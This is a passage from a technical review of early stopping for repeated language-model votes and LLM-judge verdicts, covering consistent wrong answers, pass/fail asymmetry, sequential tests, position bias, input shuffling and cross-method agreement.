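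The ordinary vote correlation did not reveal this influence. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it was 0.957 before the copies read each other's answers and 0.916 afterwards. Bertalanič and Fortuna adjusted for the difficulty of each question, using the accuracy of the first, separate answers. The adjusted correlation was 0.74 when the copies read each other's answers and 0.04 when they read answers to unrelated questions. These figures are rough, because any change in accuracy between rounds also counts as dependence, and on GSM-Hard the method gave impossible values above one. They still show that a high vote correlation can come entirely from the questions, and that it can fall even when votes influence each other.

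To detect dependence, a developer needs several separate sets of votes on the same question. A single set may look normal, because votes from one shared opening are indistinguishable from independent votes by a more consistent judge. With 16 independent votes and θ = 0.6, the share of "pass" votes should vary between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.39 in the shared-opening example. Caching can instead make every set identical, so the developer should also check for long responses that match word for word.

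## How often is a quickly settled verdict wrong?

In the beta-binomial example, 14% of runs with four unanimous votes gave the wrong verdict, mostly because the judge's most likely verdict was wrong. The equivalent figure for a real model would be the error rate among questions on which a rule stopped early. Tests of stopping rules rarely report this and usually give accuracy over all questions, which mixes early stops with runs that reached the cap. The nearest measurements come from studies that asked a model the same questions many times and counted how often it was wrong when its answers agreed.

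### Unanimous answers from current models

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked six current language models 1,700 multiple-choice questions, eight times each. The questions covered graduate-level subjects and law exams, and had 4 to 32 options. The options appeared once in their original order, once reversed and six times in random order.

| Model | All eight answers agreed | Wrong when all eight agreed |
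|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 80.9% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.5–76.5% | 19.0–20.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 46.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.0% | 17.8% |

About one in five unanimous answers was wrong. Unanimity was still informative, because single answers from these models were wrong 28% to 44% of the time. The questions were hard and the models ran at low reasoning effort, so the rates would probably be lower on easier questions.

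GPT-6.1-sol's first answer was wrong on 485 of the 1,700 questions. It gave the same wrong answer all eight times on about 300 of those, so every rule that counts votes would have accepted that answer.

Repeated judgements normally use the same prompt each time, but here the order of the options changed. That made little difference for GPT-6.1-sol, which agreed with itself on 82.0% of questions when the order stayed fixed. Its unanimous answers are therefore probably wrong about as often with a fixed prompt as they were here.

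The Beta rule stops after four unanimous votes rather than eight, and the beta-binomial model can estimate how much this affects the error rate. The model reproduces how often GPT-6.1-sol was right all eight times if the vote correlation is about 0.85, far above the 0.3 in the earlier example. It then predicts that 26% of unanimous runs of four are wrong, compared with 25% of unanimous runs of eight. Both figures are slightly too high because the model treats all wrong answers as the same answer. But they suggest that waiting for four more matching votes would hardly have reduced the error rate. In the earlier example, the same wait reduced it from 14% to 8%.

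Song and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to a supplied list of options, and twelve models that imitate it. One of these, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, gave the same answer all eight times on every question when the options stayed in the same order. It was wrong on 887 of the 1,700 questions (52%). Its unanimous answers were therefore wrong as often as its single answers, so agreement did not help identify which answers were correct.

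How often a unanimous answer is wrong depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the model. When the options changed order, the two versions of Jev were wrong on 37% to 38% of their unanimous answers in the main set, compared with 8% to 9% on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which were easier for them.

### Small models on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The main finding is that majority voting "backfires" on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, meaning that the 64-vote majority is less likely to be right than a single sample.

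Voting nevertheless raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. In practice, a question backfires whenever the majority is wrong and at least one sample is right, so high backfire rates are unavoidable when the majority is wrong on more than 60% of questions. Accuracy can still rise even with many backfires if the losses are small. If 10% of the samples on a question are correct and the majority is wrong, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 10% to zero. If 40% are correct and that is enough to win, voting raises the chance from 40% to 100%.

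Bahuguna's figures on agreement are more useful to a developer who stops early:

| Share of votes for the leading answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: leading answer wrong | Llama: questions | Llama: leading answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 66.1% | 79 | 69.6% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 72.3% | 84 | 66.7% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 47.5% | 35 | 71.4% |

Strong agreement reduced Qwen's error rate but left it close to one half, and it did not reduce Llama's. However, Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing, and its highest-agreement group has only 35 questions, so the Llama result is weak evidence about how a capable judge would perform.

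Bahuguna also tested a simple form of early stopping. The program drew eight samples and accepted the leading answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise it took the majority of 64 votes. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about 0.1 percentage points below the full vote. The program used an average of 40.4 samples for Qwen and 45.6 for Llama, saving 37% and 29%. It therefore worked well as a stopping rule, but Bahuguna counts it as a failure because the aim was to identify the questions on which voting does harm. The answers it accepted were often wrong, but the full vote would often have given wrong answers too.

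The model's confidence was no guide to which samples to trust. Bahuguna sampled Qwen again and compared the probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically over 700 million times as probable as any other. The model's reasoning has apparently settled the answer by the time it writes the letter. Across the whole benchmark, correct samples were slightly more likely than wrong ones to show a very large gap, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference among samples on the same question.

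### Why wrong answers agree

Agreement on a wrong answer could mean that votes influence one another, or that the model prefers the wrong answer on that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They collected several sets of votes on each question, estimated the model's preferences from all but one set, and simulated independent votes with those preferences. They then checked how much of the agreement in wrong majorities the simulation reproduced.

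For five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, it reproduced essentially all of it, on both GPQA Diamond and AIME competition maths. For the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The unexplained part may come from preferences that differ between sets of votes, or from how another team collected the GPT-4.1 data, since those files do not record the sampling temperature. The open-weight results, which followed one fixed procedure, support the simpler account that the votes are independent and the mode is wrong.

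Wrong majorities tended to be weaker than correct ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the level of agreement distinguishes the two and found values from 0.61 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer can therefore use agreement to rank verdicts by reliability, but not to confirm that a particular verdict is correct.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors can be just as consistent. Bahuguna cites a separate group, also led by a Zhang, that tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly. When the group reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors still had a consistency score of at least 0.8.

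Long reasoning does not remove the problem either. In Li and Li's test of Qwen3-14B on 100 maths problems, at least 16 of the first 17 calls gave the same answer in 183 of 200 runs. The full vote was wrong in 23 runs. At most 17 of those were among the less consistent runs, so at least six of the consistent runs were wrong, and their error rate was between 3% and 13%.

### Correct answers that appear but never win

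Majority accuracy rises towards the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct, then levels off. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, can keep growing long after that. On 500 maths problems with 256 samples each, Llama-3.2-1B reached 88% coverage, but its majority accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. On the easier GSM8K problems, Llama-3-8B reached 100% coverage and 87% majority accuracy.

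Li and Li found the same pattern in the public samples on 128 MATH problems:

| | Llama-3-8B, 16 votes | Llama-3-8B, 1,024 votes | Llama-3-70B, 16 votes | Llama-3-70B, 1,024 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer appeared | 66.4% | 91.6% | 80.0% | 95.2% |
| Correct answer won | 38.8% | 43.2% | 58.6% | 60.4% |

With 64 times as many votes, the larger model produced a correct answer at least once on many more problems, but that answer won the vote on hardly any of those additional problems. Across all of Li and Li's tests with a cap of 16, between 2% and 46% of the runs that produced the correct answer at least once ended on a wrong one. The lowest figure was for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K and the highest was for Qwen3.5-4B on a word-sorting task. For Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of their newer models, the figure was 11% on multiple-choice questions.

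Early stopping could cut off a correct answer before it appears, but such an answer would seldom have won the vote. When the correct answer to a MATH problem first appeared in the second half of a 16-vote run, it won 8% of the time for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one.

Coverage means little for a judge with two verdicts. A pass/fail judge that is wrong 90% of the time on a question will still give the correct verdict at least once in 16 votes in 81% of runs, which does not show that it can recognise the right verdict.

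### Dividing the error into two parts

An early verdict can be wrong because the mode is wrong, or because sampling stopped on a wrong verdict although the mode was right. More votes repair only the second kind of error. There is also a small credit, for questions where the mode is wrong but the early verdict happens to be right. Over a set of questions,

error rate of early verdicts = (mode wrong) + (mode right, early verdict wrong) − (mode wrong, early verdict right),

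where each bracket is a share of all questions. As votes accumulate, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the first does not change.

The public MATH samples allow an estimate, because 10,000 samples per problem show fairly reliably which answer is the mode. Li and Li found it to be wrong on 57.0% of problems for Llama-3-8B and 39.8% for Llama-3-70B. Bay and Yearick give the accuracy of single samples from the same collection. Subtracting the wrong-mode share from each error rate leaves the net effect of stopping after a limited number of votes:

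| Votes | Llama-3-8B: error | Llama-3-8B: due to stopping | Llama-3-70B: error | Llama-3-70B: due to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 16 points | 52% | 12 points |
| 16 | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 41.4% | 1.6 points |
| 1,024 | 56.8% | −0.2 points | 39.6% | −0.2 points |

At 16 votes, the rate of wrong modes (cases where the most common verdict is wrong) is equal to 93% of the smaller model's error rate and 96% of the larger one's. Even with a single vote, wrong modes account for more than three quarters of the error rate. The small negative values at 1,024 votes are within the noise.

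These rows describe fixed numbers of votes. An adaptive rule with a cap of 16 may be less accurate than a fixed 16 votes because it can stop early, but the difference can be very small. In Li and Li's replay of 1,200 multiple-choice questions with Qwen3.5-4B, the Beta rule was wrong on 279 questions and the full vote on 278.

Voting seems to repair no more errors in the best current models than in Llama-3, an old model family. In Song and colleagues' test, taking the most common of GPT-6.1-sol's eight answers raised accuracy by only 0.46 percentage points over a single answer, against an error rate of about 28%. GLM-5.3-Flash, whose answers agreed with each other much less often, gained 5.63 points. Voting, and therefore the choice of when to stop, matters more for a model whose answers are inconsistent.

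### When stopping early helps by accident

When the model's more likely verdict on a pass/fail question is wrong, stopping early on the less likely verdict gives the correct answer. If the wrong verdict has probability θ = 0.6, a single vote is right 40% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the Beta rule and 21.3% for the full 16-vote majority.

If the mode is right on a question with the same θ, those percentages are error rates. With two verdicts, stopping early therefore raises overall accuracy only if wrong modes outnumber right ones on the close questions. If 60 of 100 questions with θ = 0.6 have a wrong mode, a single vote would be right on 48 of the 100 on average. The full vote and the Beta rule would both be right on about 44, with the Beta rule ahead by less than a tenth of a question. Missing a wrong mode by chance helps a developer who takes one vote far more than one who uses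 a careful stopping rule, and it hardly ever happens on clear questions.

In Bahuguna's results, voting did Qwen the most harm on a question where about 47% of the samples were correct, but another answer was more common and won the 64-sample vote. Gains on other questions can offset such losses almost exactly. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside for the main test, Qwen's accuracy was 31.82% with one sample and 31.79% with 64.

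A developer who knew where the mode was wrong could exploit this. Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question, from one to 64, which raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Part of that gain came from choosing the number of votes using the same samples that were used to measure accuracy. Bahuguna estimates the real potential gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Bahuguna also tried 22 versions of the agreement test, with four or eight initial samples and various thresholds, and none did meaningfully better than always taking 64 votes.

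## What changes when the votes are a judge's verdicts?

Most tests of stopping rules use mathematics or multiple-choice questions. A judge that assesses a response, or decides whether an agent may take an action, usually gives one of only two verdicts. One kind of mistake is often worse than the other, and how the developer presents the material can change the verdict.

### Winning with 30% of the votes

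Suppose a model answers a maths problem correctly with probability 0.3 and gives each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. The correct answer is the mode, so it wins if the model votes often enough. If a pass/fail judge is right with the same probability, the other 70% of its votes all go to the wrong verdict. Direct calculation shows how different the outcomes are:

| | Maths problem | Pass/fail judgement |
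|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Correct answer leads after 16 votes | 63% | 2.6% |
| Correct answer ties for first place | 15% | 4.9% |
| Correct, if the first four votes agree | 92% | 3% |

In the maths problem, four matching votes are good evidence of a correct answer because wrong answers rarely match, but in the pass/fail case such agreement nearly always means that the judge is wrong.

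Open-ended questions have this advantage only if the wrong votes are scattered. Li and Li emphasise that a recurring wrong answer can decide the final vote. If one wrong answer in the maths problem had a probability of 0.35, it would eventually win there too.

When a judge can choose from more than two verdicts, the most common one can fall short of a majority. Suppose the judge returns "pass" with probability 0.4, "fail: inaccurate" with 0.3 and "fail: unsafe" with 0.3. "Pass" is the most common verdict, although 60% of responses reject the item. If the developer only needs to know whether the item passes, the program should merge the two kinds of "fail" before counting.

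### When a false pass costs more

Approving a harmful action may do far more harm than sending a harmless one for review. A developer can allow for this by requiring a larger lead for "pass" than for "fail", and can calculate both leads with the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

Suppose the test again compares a 0.6 probability of "pass" with a 0.4 probability. The developer accepts a 1% chance of returning "pass" when the probability is 0.4 (a false pass), and a 10% chance of returning "fail" when it is 0.6 (a false fail). Wald's thresholds for the likelihood ratio are then

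A = (1 − 0.10) / 0.01 = 90 and B = 0.10 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.101.

Each vote still changes the ratio by a factor of 1.5, so reaching the upper threshold takes a lead of ln 90 / ln 1.5 = 11.1 votes, and reaching the lower one takes ln(1/0.101) / ln 1.5 = 5.7. "Pass" therefore needs a lead of 12 and "fail" a lead of six. With no cap, the results are:

| Probability of a "pass" vote | Returns "pass" | Returns "fail" | Average votes |
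|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost never | almost always | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 72 |
| 0.6 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 52 |
| 0.9 | almost always | almost never | 15 |

Both error rates are slightly below their targets because leads are whole numbers. As before, the targets do not cover questions between 0.4 and 0.6. When "fail" is only slightly more likely than "pass", the rule returns "pass" in nearly a third of runs.

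With a cap of 16 votes, "pass" can reach its required 12-vote lead only at 12–0, 13–1 or 14–2. A judge that votes "pass" 90% of the time reaches that lead in 79% of runs. The developer must decide what happens to the rest. "Fail" or human review is the safer default, because returning the simple majority at the cap would raise the false-pass rate to 14% when the judge votes "pass" 40% of the time.

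The Beta rule suits this cap better with separate thresholds for "pass" and "fail". If "pass" needs a posterior of 0.99 and "fail" only 0.90, "pass" needs at least six votes, while sampling can stop on "fail" when it leads 3–0, 5–1, 6–2, 8–3 or 9–4. Before the sixteenth vote, the rule returns a false pass in 0.6% of runs when the probability of a "pass" vote is 0.4, and a false fail in 11.3% when it is 0.6. It confirms 89% of the clear passes.

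All these rates measure how often the rule misidentifies the mode, not how often the verdict is wrong. If the judge votes "pass" 90% of the time on a harmful action, the SPRT approves that action in all but about two runs in a million. If "pass" is the clear mode on 5% of harmful actions, about 5% of harmful actions will get through even if the rule requires a much larger lead.

Sometimes false alarms do more harm than missed failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes a system at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, where a second model did not corroborate 94% of 140,000 reported failures. The team therefore required a "fail" to be unanimous, which lets some bad items through. If the judge votes "fail" on a bad item 90% of the time, all five votes will be "fail" in 59% of runs, and the rule will clear the item in the other 41%.

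*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* reports that the share of flagged failures that were genuine rose from 0.6% to 48.9%, while the final system still caught all 570 severe failures in a synthetic test set. But the team also changed judge models and softened the criteria, and five of the 21 evaluators used only one call, so the improvement cannot all be credited to repeated voting.

### Ties and unreadable responses

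An odd cap on the number of votes prevents ties if there are only two possible verdicts and every response is readable. Otherwise, a tie can count as the verdict that would do less harm if wrong, such as "fail" when a false pass is worse than a false fail. *SLMJury* (2026), which combines three judges' verdicts, returns "undefined" when no verdict has a majority.

A "tie" verdict means that the judge rated two responses equally good, which is different from a tied vote. Yagubyan allowed this third verdict, so the leading verdict could have less than half the votes. On one reasoning task, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's votes went against the leading verdict, which had only 22 of the 50 votes. A stopping rule has to count "tie" as a third verdict when the judge can return it.

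Some responses contain no readable verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), this happened on two to four of 300 claims per judge. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) allows up to three attempts to get a valid judgement. *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing agent evaluations, leaves refusals and failed calls out of the vote, and warns that readers must consider the number of usable votes when interpreting agreement.

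Retrying or discarding responses with no readable verdict is harmless only if they are equally common for both verdicts. Suppose the judge reaches "fail" in 55% of responses, but its explanations for "fail" are longer and 30% of them hit the length limit before the verdict. Readable "fail" votes then make up 38.5% of all responses, compared with 45% for "pass". Most readable votes are therefore "pass", and more retries would only reinforce that result. When a false pass is the worse error, a developer can count each unreadable response as a vote against "pass".

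### Scores instead of verdicts

A judge that gives scores from one to ten may never settle on one number, even when its average is stable. The developer can turn each score into a verdict and take a vote, or average the scores and turn the average into a verdict, but the results can differ. If the pass mark is seven and the scores are 6, 6, 6, 10 and 10, "fail" wins the vote 3–2, but the average of 7.6 passes. The stopping rule must match the method that produces the final verdict.

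Average scores also reveal when a judge confidently chooses between responses it scores almost equally. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner between responses whose average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With that much noise, estimating a 0.19-point difference to within 0.19 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 77 scores for each response. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages repeated scores for four candidate responses and counts a tie for the highest average as an error.

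In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) study the related problem of how to divide a fixed number of calls among many items so that the largest error in any item's average score is as small as possible. If the variance of each item's scores is known, their method sends the next call to the item with the highest variance divided by the number of calls it has already received, so each item ends up with calls in proportion to its variance. When the variances are unknown, a version called ROBIN-HOOD first scores every item equally often, then applies the same rule using cautious upper estimates of the variances.

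The ROBIN-HOOD experiments used two small judges to score 1,000 prompt-response pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, on four qualities such as helpfulness. The judges scored each pair 30 times per quality, and the simulations drew from these stored scores. With 50,000 calls, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error was 16% to 36% lower than equal allocation's.

Saha and colleagues also report that the method needs about half as many calls to reach the same error, but their results only partly support this. ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 calls beat equal allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and did worse in the other four. The equal first phase alone took about 20 calls per item, more than the 16-vote cap used in the examples here.

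The method also targets the "pass" rate rather than the majority verdict. If "pass" counts as one and "fail" as zero, the variance is 0.09 at θ = 0.9 and 0.24 at θ = 0.6, so the close question gets 2.7 times as many votes. Identifying its more likely verdict with the same reliability would take roughly 43 times as many, because the number needed depends on the variance divided by the squared distance of θ from one half. Allocating votes by variance therefore makes estimates of the "pass" rate similarly precise across questions but leaves close majorities much less certain.

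### Which response comes first

A judge comparing two responses may favour the one it reads first. Yagubyan reports that the first response won the majority on 21 of 29 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini, though the second result could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini had written one response in every pair, so a preference for its own writing could explain part of its result.

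Early stopping can turn a judge's position bias into a verdict. Suppose the judge picks whichever response is shown first 90% of the time, regardless of content, and the developer plans eight votes with response X first and eight with response Y first. If the X-first votes are collected first, the Beta rule settles on X within eight votes in 87% of runs, before any Y-first votes are collected. If the Y-first votes are collected first, the rule is equally likely to settle on Y.

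Over both orders, this judge has no preference, so any early winner is a mistake. With a cap of 16, the way the developer arranges the calls has a large effect:

| Order of presentation | Stops early on X | Stops early on Y |
|---|---|---|
| First eight calls all show X first | at least 87% | under 1% |
| Random order on every call | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| One call in each order, checking only after both | 1.5% | 1.5% |

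The last method works best here because the order preference cancels within each pair of calls.

A stricter method calls the judge once in each order and counts the pair as one vote only if both calls pick the same winner. Let a be the probability that X wins when shown first, and b the probability that it wins when shown second. Both calls pick X with probability ab and Y with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The first probability is larger exactly when a + b > 1, so this method has the same mode as the average over both orders. The judge in the example would pick different winners in 82% of pairs, so its preference depends mostly on position.

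*Rehearse* (2026) uses this agreement test when a judge predicts which proposed changes to a research system will work. Requiring both orders to agree reduced the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 percentage points, but left some comparisons without a verdict. Ayyagari did not check both orders at scale in a study that cost about $5,000, because doing so would have roughly doubled the cost of the pairwise judgements.

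### Stopping a debate on a judge's scores

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses the SPRT to decide when to stop the debate. After each round, a judge scores from zero to one how closely the answers agree. The test compares how likely that score is in debates that reach a correct answer with how likely it is in debates that do not, using distributions fitted to 40 questions with known answers. It adds up the evidence over at most eight rounds.

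GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated up to 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.6 also acting as the judge:

| | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: calls | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round and a majority vote | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Stopping with the SPRT | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

On the GSM8K maths problems, the SPRT used 73% fewer calls than five rounds. But a vote after one round used even fewer and was at least as accurate, though the accuracy differences are within the range of chance. On the multiple-choice MMLU questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the cap. In the calibration data, the judge's average score was 0.95 for debates that ended on a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended on a correct one, so the test could barely use the scores to tell wrong answers from correct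 ones.

Morandi regards the MMLU result as a useful warning that the judge's scores are uninformative. However, the calibration had already shown this, so it wasn't necessary to run the full debates to find out. The calibration is also fragile, because it includes very little data on debates that go wrong. At the accuracy of the five-round debates, 40 questions would include only about 0.4 wrong answers on GSM8K and 2.5 on MMLU.

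The models read one another's answers, so scores from successive rounds are not independent, which violates an assumption of the SPRT. Morandi simulated the effect with a target of 5% for each error rate. The simulated rates were 1.5% and 1.7% with independent scores, and rose to 6.5% and 7.2% when the correlation between successive rounds was 0.6. The simulated score distributions were much easier to tell apart than the real MMLU ones, so these results do not establish the error rates of real debates.

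In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) have the judges debate each other. Their method models how the number of correct judges varies across tasks, and stops the debate when that distribution barely changes between rounds. They report higher accuracy than majority voting. But a stable distribution over many tasks does not show that the majority on any one task is settled.

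### Direct tests are scarce

No published study appears to take repeated verdicts from one judge on the same prompt, stop when the majority looks settled, and compare the result with both the full vote and human labels. The MagicSchool system comes closest in practice, but it requires unanimity for "fail", and there is no report of what the remaining votes would have been. Other studies of repeated judging fix the number of votes in advance. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), for example, found that three rounds of judging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and that five or seven rounds did no better overall.

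*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures how many calls it takes to determine the most common verdict when each call uses a different wording of the prompt. On tasks with more than two verdicts, three calls were enough in 38% of cases and five in another 21%, while 41% needed more. The paper estimates that a classifier could save about 53% of calls by identifying cases that need only one prompt.

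That estimate is probably too high. It is based on 69% of all cases taking a single call, but 69% is the share of one-prompt cases that the classifier recognises. If half of all cases were one-prompt cases, and the classifier made no mistakes on the other half, the saving would be about 27%.

In *Knowing When to Stop: Predicting Execution-Consistency Convergence in Text-to-SQL*, Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026) studied repeated correct/incorrect verdicts on database queries written by GPT-4.1. They ran each of 127 questions 100 times and trained a program to predict when the majority's share would stay within five percentage points for the next 30 runs. The program used 35% fewer calls than a Beta-based rule that waited for a precise estimate of the share, which usually takes far more votes than identifying the leading verdict.

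The verdicts in that test came from comparing each query's result with a known answer, not from a language model. Random errors stood in for a judge's mistakes, so the test did not cover shared errors. The study does support treating separate runs as independent, since the average correlation between successive verdicts on a question was close to zero.

Two other studies use judges but have different reasons for stopping. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) determines how many samples are needed to estimate how well judges perform on a dataset. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) determines which of several different judges to call.

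Yagubyan suggests taking five to ten votes to find the close comparisons and 20 to 50 for those, but did not test this procedure. The study's averages can be used to estimate roughly how many votes the Beta rule would need with a cap of 16. If 97.1% of votes agreed on every steady task and 76.4% on every unsteady one, the rule would use about 4.4 votes on each steady task and 9.0 on each unsteady one. Over the 29 tasks it would average 6.8 votes, 58% fewer than the cap. The real tasks varied around those averages, and some votes were ties, so only a replay of the recorded votes could show the actual reduction and how many verdicts would change.

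## Can varied prompts, other models or a refusal to answer prevent shared errors?

If the judge's most likely verdict is wrong, more votes from the same prompt only make the majority more likely to settle on it. A useful remedy must either make the correct verdict the most likely one or flag the verdict as doubtful so that the developer can have someone check it.

### Shuffling the input

To test whether varying the input could change the result of a vote, Li and Li gave Qwen3.5-4B lists of 16 words to sort and drew 16 responses per list. In one condition, every call showed the words in the same order. In the other, a program shuffled them before each call. On 256 lists, shuffling raised majority accuracy from 57.4% to 78.5%, although it did not make single responses more accurate.

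Shuffling helped by scattering the wrong votes. The chance that two responses to the same list gave the same wrong answer fell from 9.1% to 3.7%, so the correct answer had less competition from any single wrong answer. Li and Li prove that merging several wrong answers into one can never improve majority accuracy. In their example, a response is correct with probability 0.3, unreadable with probability 0.1 and wrong otherwise. The correct answer wins a 16-call vote 7.4% of the time if every wrong vote goes to the same answer, and 88.7% of the time if the wrong votes are spread evenly over 32 answers.

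A pass/fail judge cannot benefit in this way, because all its wrong votes go to the same verdict. Shuffling can still help if the order of the material affects the verdict when it shouldn't. Suppose a judge reads several documents, and its votes are right 90% of the time under 70% of the possible orders, but only 10% of the time under the others. A single vote under a randomly chosen order is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the developer picks one random order and keeps it for all votes on a question, the mode is wrong on 30% of questions. If the order changes randomly on every call, the mode is correct on every question, and a 16-vote majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

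Shuffling lowers accuracy when most orders mislead the judge. If only 30% of orders favour the correct verdict, a fixed order gives the right majority on about 30% of questions, and shuffling reduces this to about 10%. Shuffling also doesn't correct a misunderstood criterion, which affects the verdict in every order.

The gain on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro shrank with each new test. Shuffling added 6.3 percentage points on the first set, which Li and Li had filtered, then 2.6 points on 384 new questions and 0.26 points on a hold-out of 768 (interval −1.6 to 2.1). Wrong answers still repeated less often on the new questions, but accuracy did not clearly improve. The large gain on word sorting therefore does not reliably predict the gain on other tasks, particularly judging.

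A program can also remove wrong votes before counting them. A correctly sorted list contains exactly the words it started with, so Li and Li discarded responses that had added or dropped any. On 384 new lists with shuffled inputs, this check removed 85% of the wrong votes and raised majority accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2%. The check cannot turn a correct result into a wrong one, because every correct response passes.

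This kind of check could help even with two verdicts. Suppose "pass" is wrong but has a probability of 0.6, and the judge must support each verdict with a quotation from the material. If half the "pass" responses quote text that is not there, and every "fail" response quotes genuine text, discarding the responses with false quotations leaves "fail" ahead by 0.4 to 0.3. The check can correct a wrong majority only if it removes a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the correct ones.

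### Asking for different reasoning strategies

A developer could instead vary the prompt so that some votes come from a different line of reasoning. Nitarach tried this in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 50 olympiad-level problems from the AIMO 3 competition. The model attempted each problem up to eight times, and a program cancelled the remaining attempts once four agreed. With the same prompt for every attempt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs (standard deviation 1.7).

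Nitarach then prompted the model on some attempts to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem before solving it. Two mixtures that used the original prompt for more of the attempts solved 40 problems each, and an equal mixture of all four prompts solved 38. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse. However, each mixture was run only once, and all three scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline, so they don't show whether diversity helps or hurts.

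The other strategies may have been weaker than the original. They solved 37, 39 and 36 problems when each was used for all eight attempts. By contrast, shuffling left single responses equally accurate on the word lists. A new instruction has to correct enough shared errors to make up for any new errors it introduces.

Nitarach argues that there was no improvement because sampling at a high temperature had already made the errors independent. The evidence is a negative correlation estimate for each of 19 problems, but the formula always gives a negative number. If v of N attempts at a problem are correct, it subtracts (v/N)² from v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) and divides the result by (v/N)(1 − v/N). This simplifies to −1/(N − 1) whatever v is, so eight attempts always give −0.143. The estimates therefore can't be used to tell whether the model repeats its mistakes.

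Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31 problems over three runs with the same number of attempts.

### Solving the problem in two ways

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* goes further than changing the instructions by alternating between responses that reason in words and responses that write a program to compute the answer. Its most economical version stops as soon as an answer reasoned in words matches one computed by a program, or when the Beta rule is satisfied.

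The tests covered five models and 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, mostly on mathematics and finance, with a cap of 40 responses per question. On average, the procedure stopped after one written-reasoning response and one program on 78.6% of questions. It used 4.3 responses per question and was 85.4% accurate, compared with 84.6% for 40 votes from written reasoning alone. A full vote split equally between written reasoning and programs was 85.6% accurate, so adding programs corrected the majority answer slightly more often than it made it wrong.

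Agreement between the two methods is a weaker sign of correctness than the paper's figures suggest. Depending on the model, 99.1% to 99.9% of matching answers were "safe", but the paper counts an answer as safe if it is correct *or* if the full vote would also have been wrong, so shared errors count as safe. In the failures the paper describes, running the program correctly could not help because the program and the written reasoning were based on the same misreading of the question, such as treating a recurring pay rise as a single one.

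For a judge, both methods also have to suit the question being judged. A program can test whether submitted code works, but not whether a reply is polite. And with only two possible verdicts, the methods often agree by chance. If each method is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so more than 15% of their agreements are wrong.

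### Choosing which model to ask next

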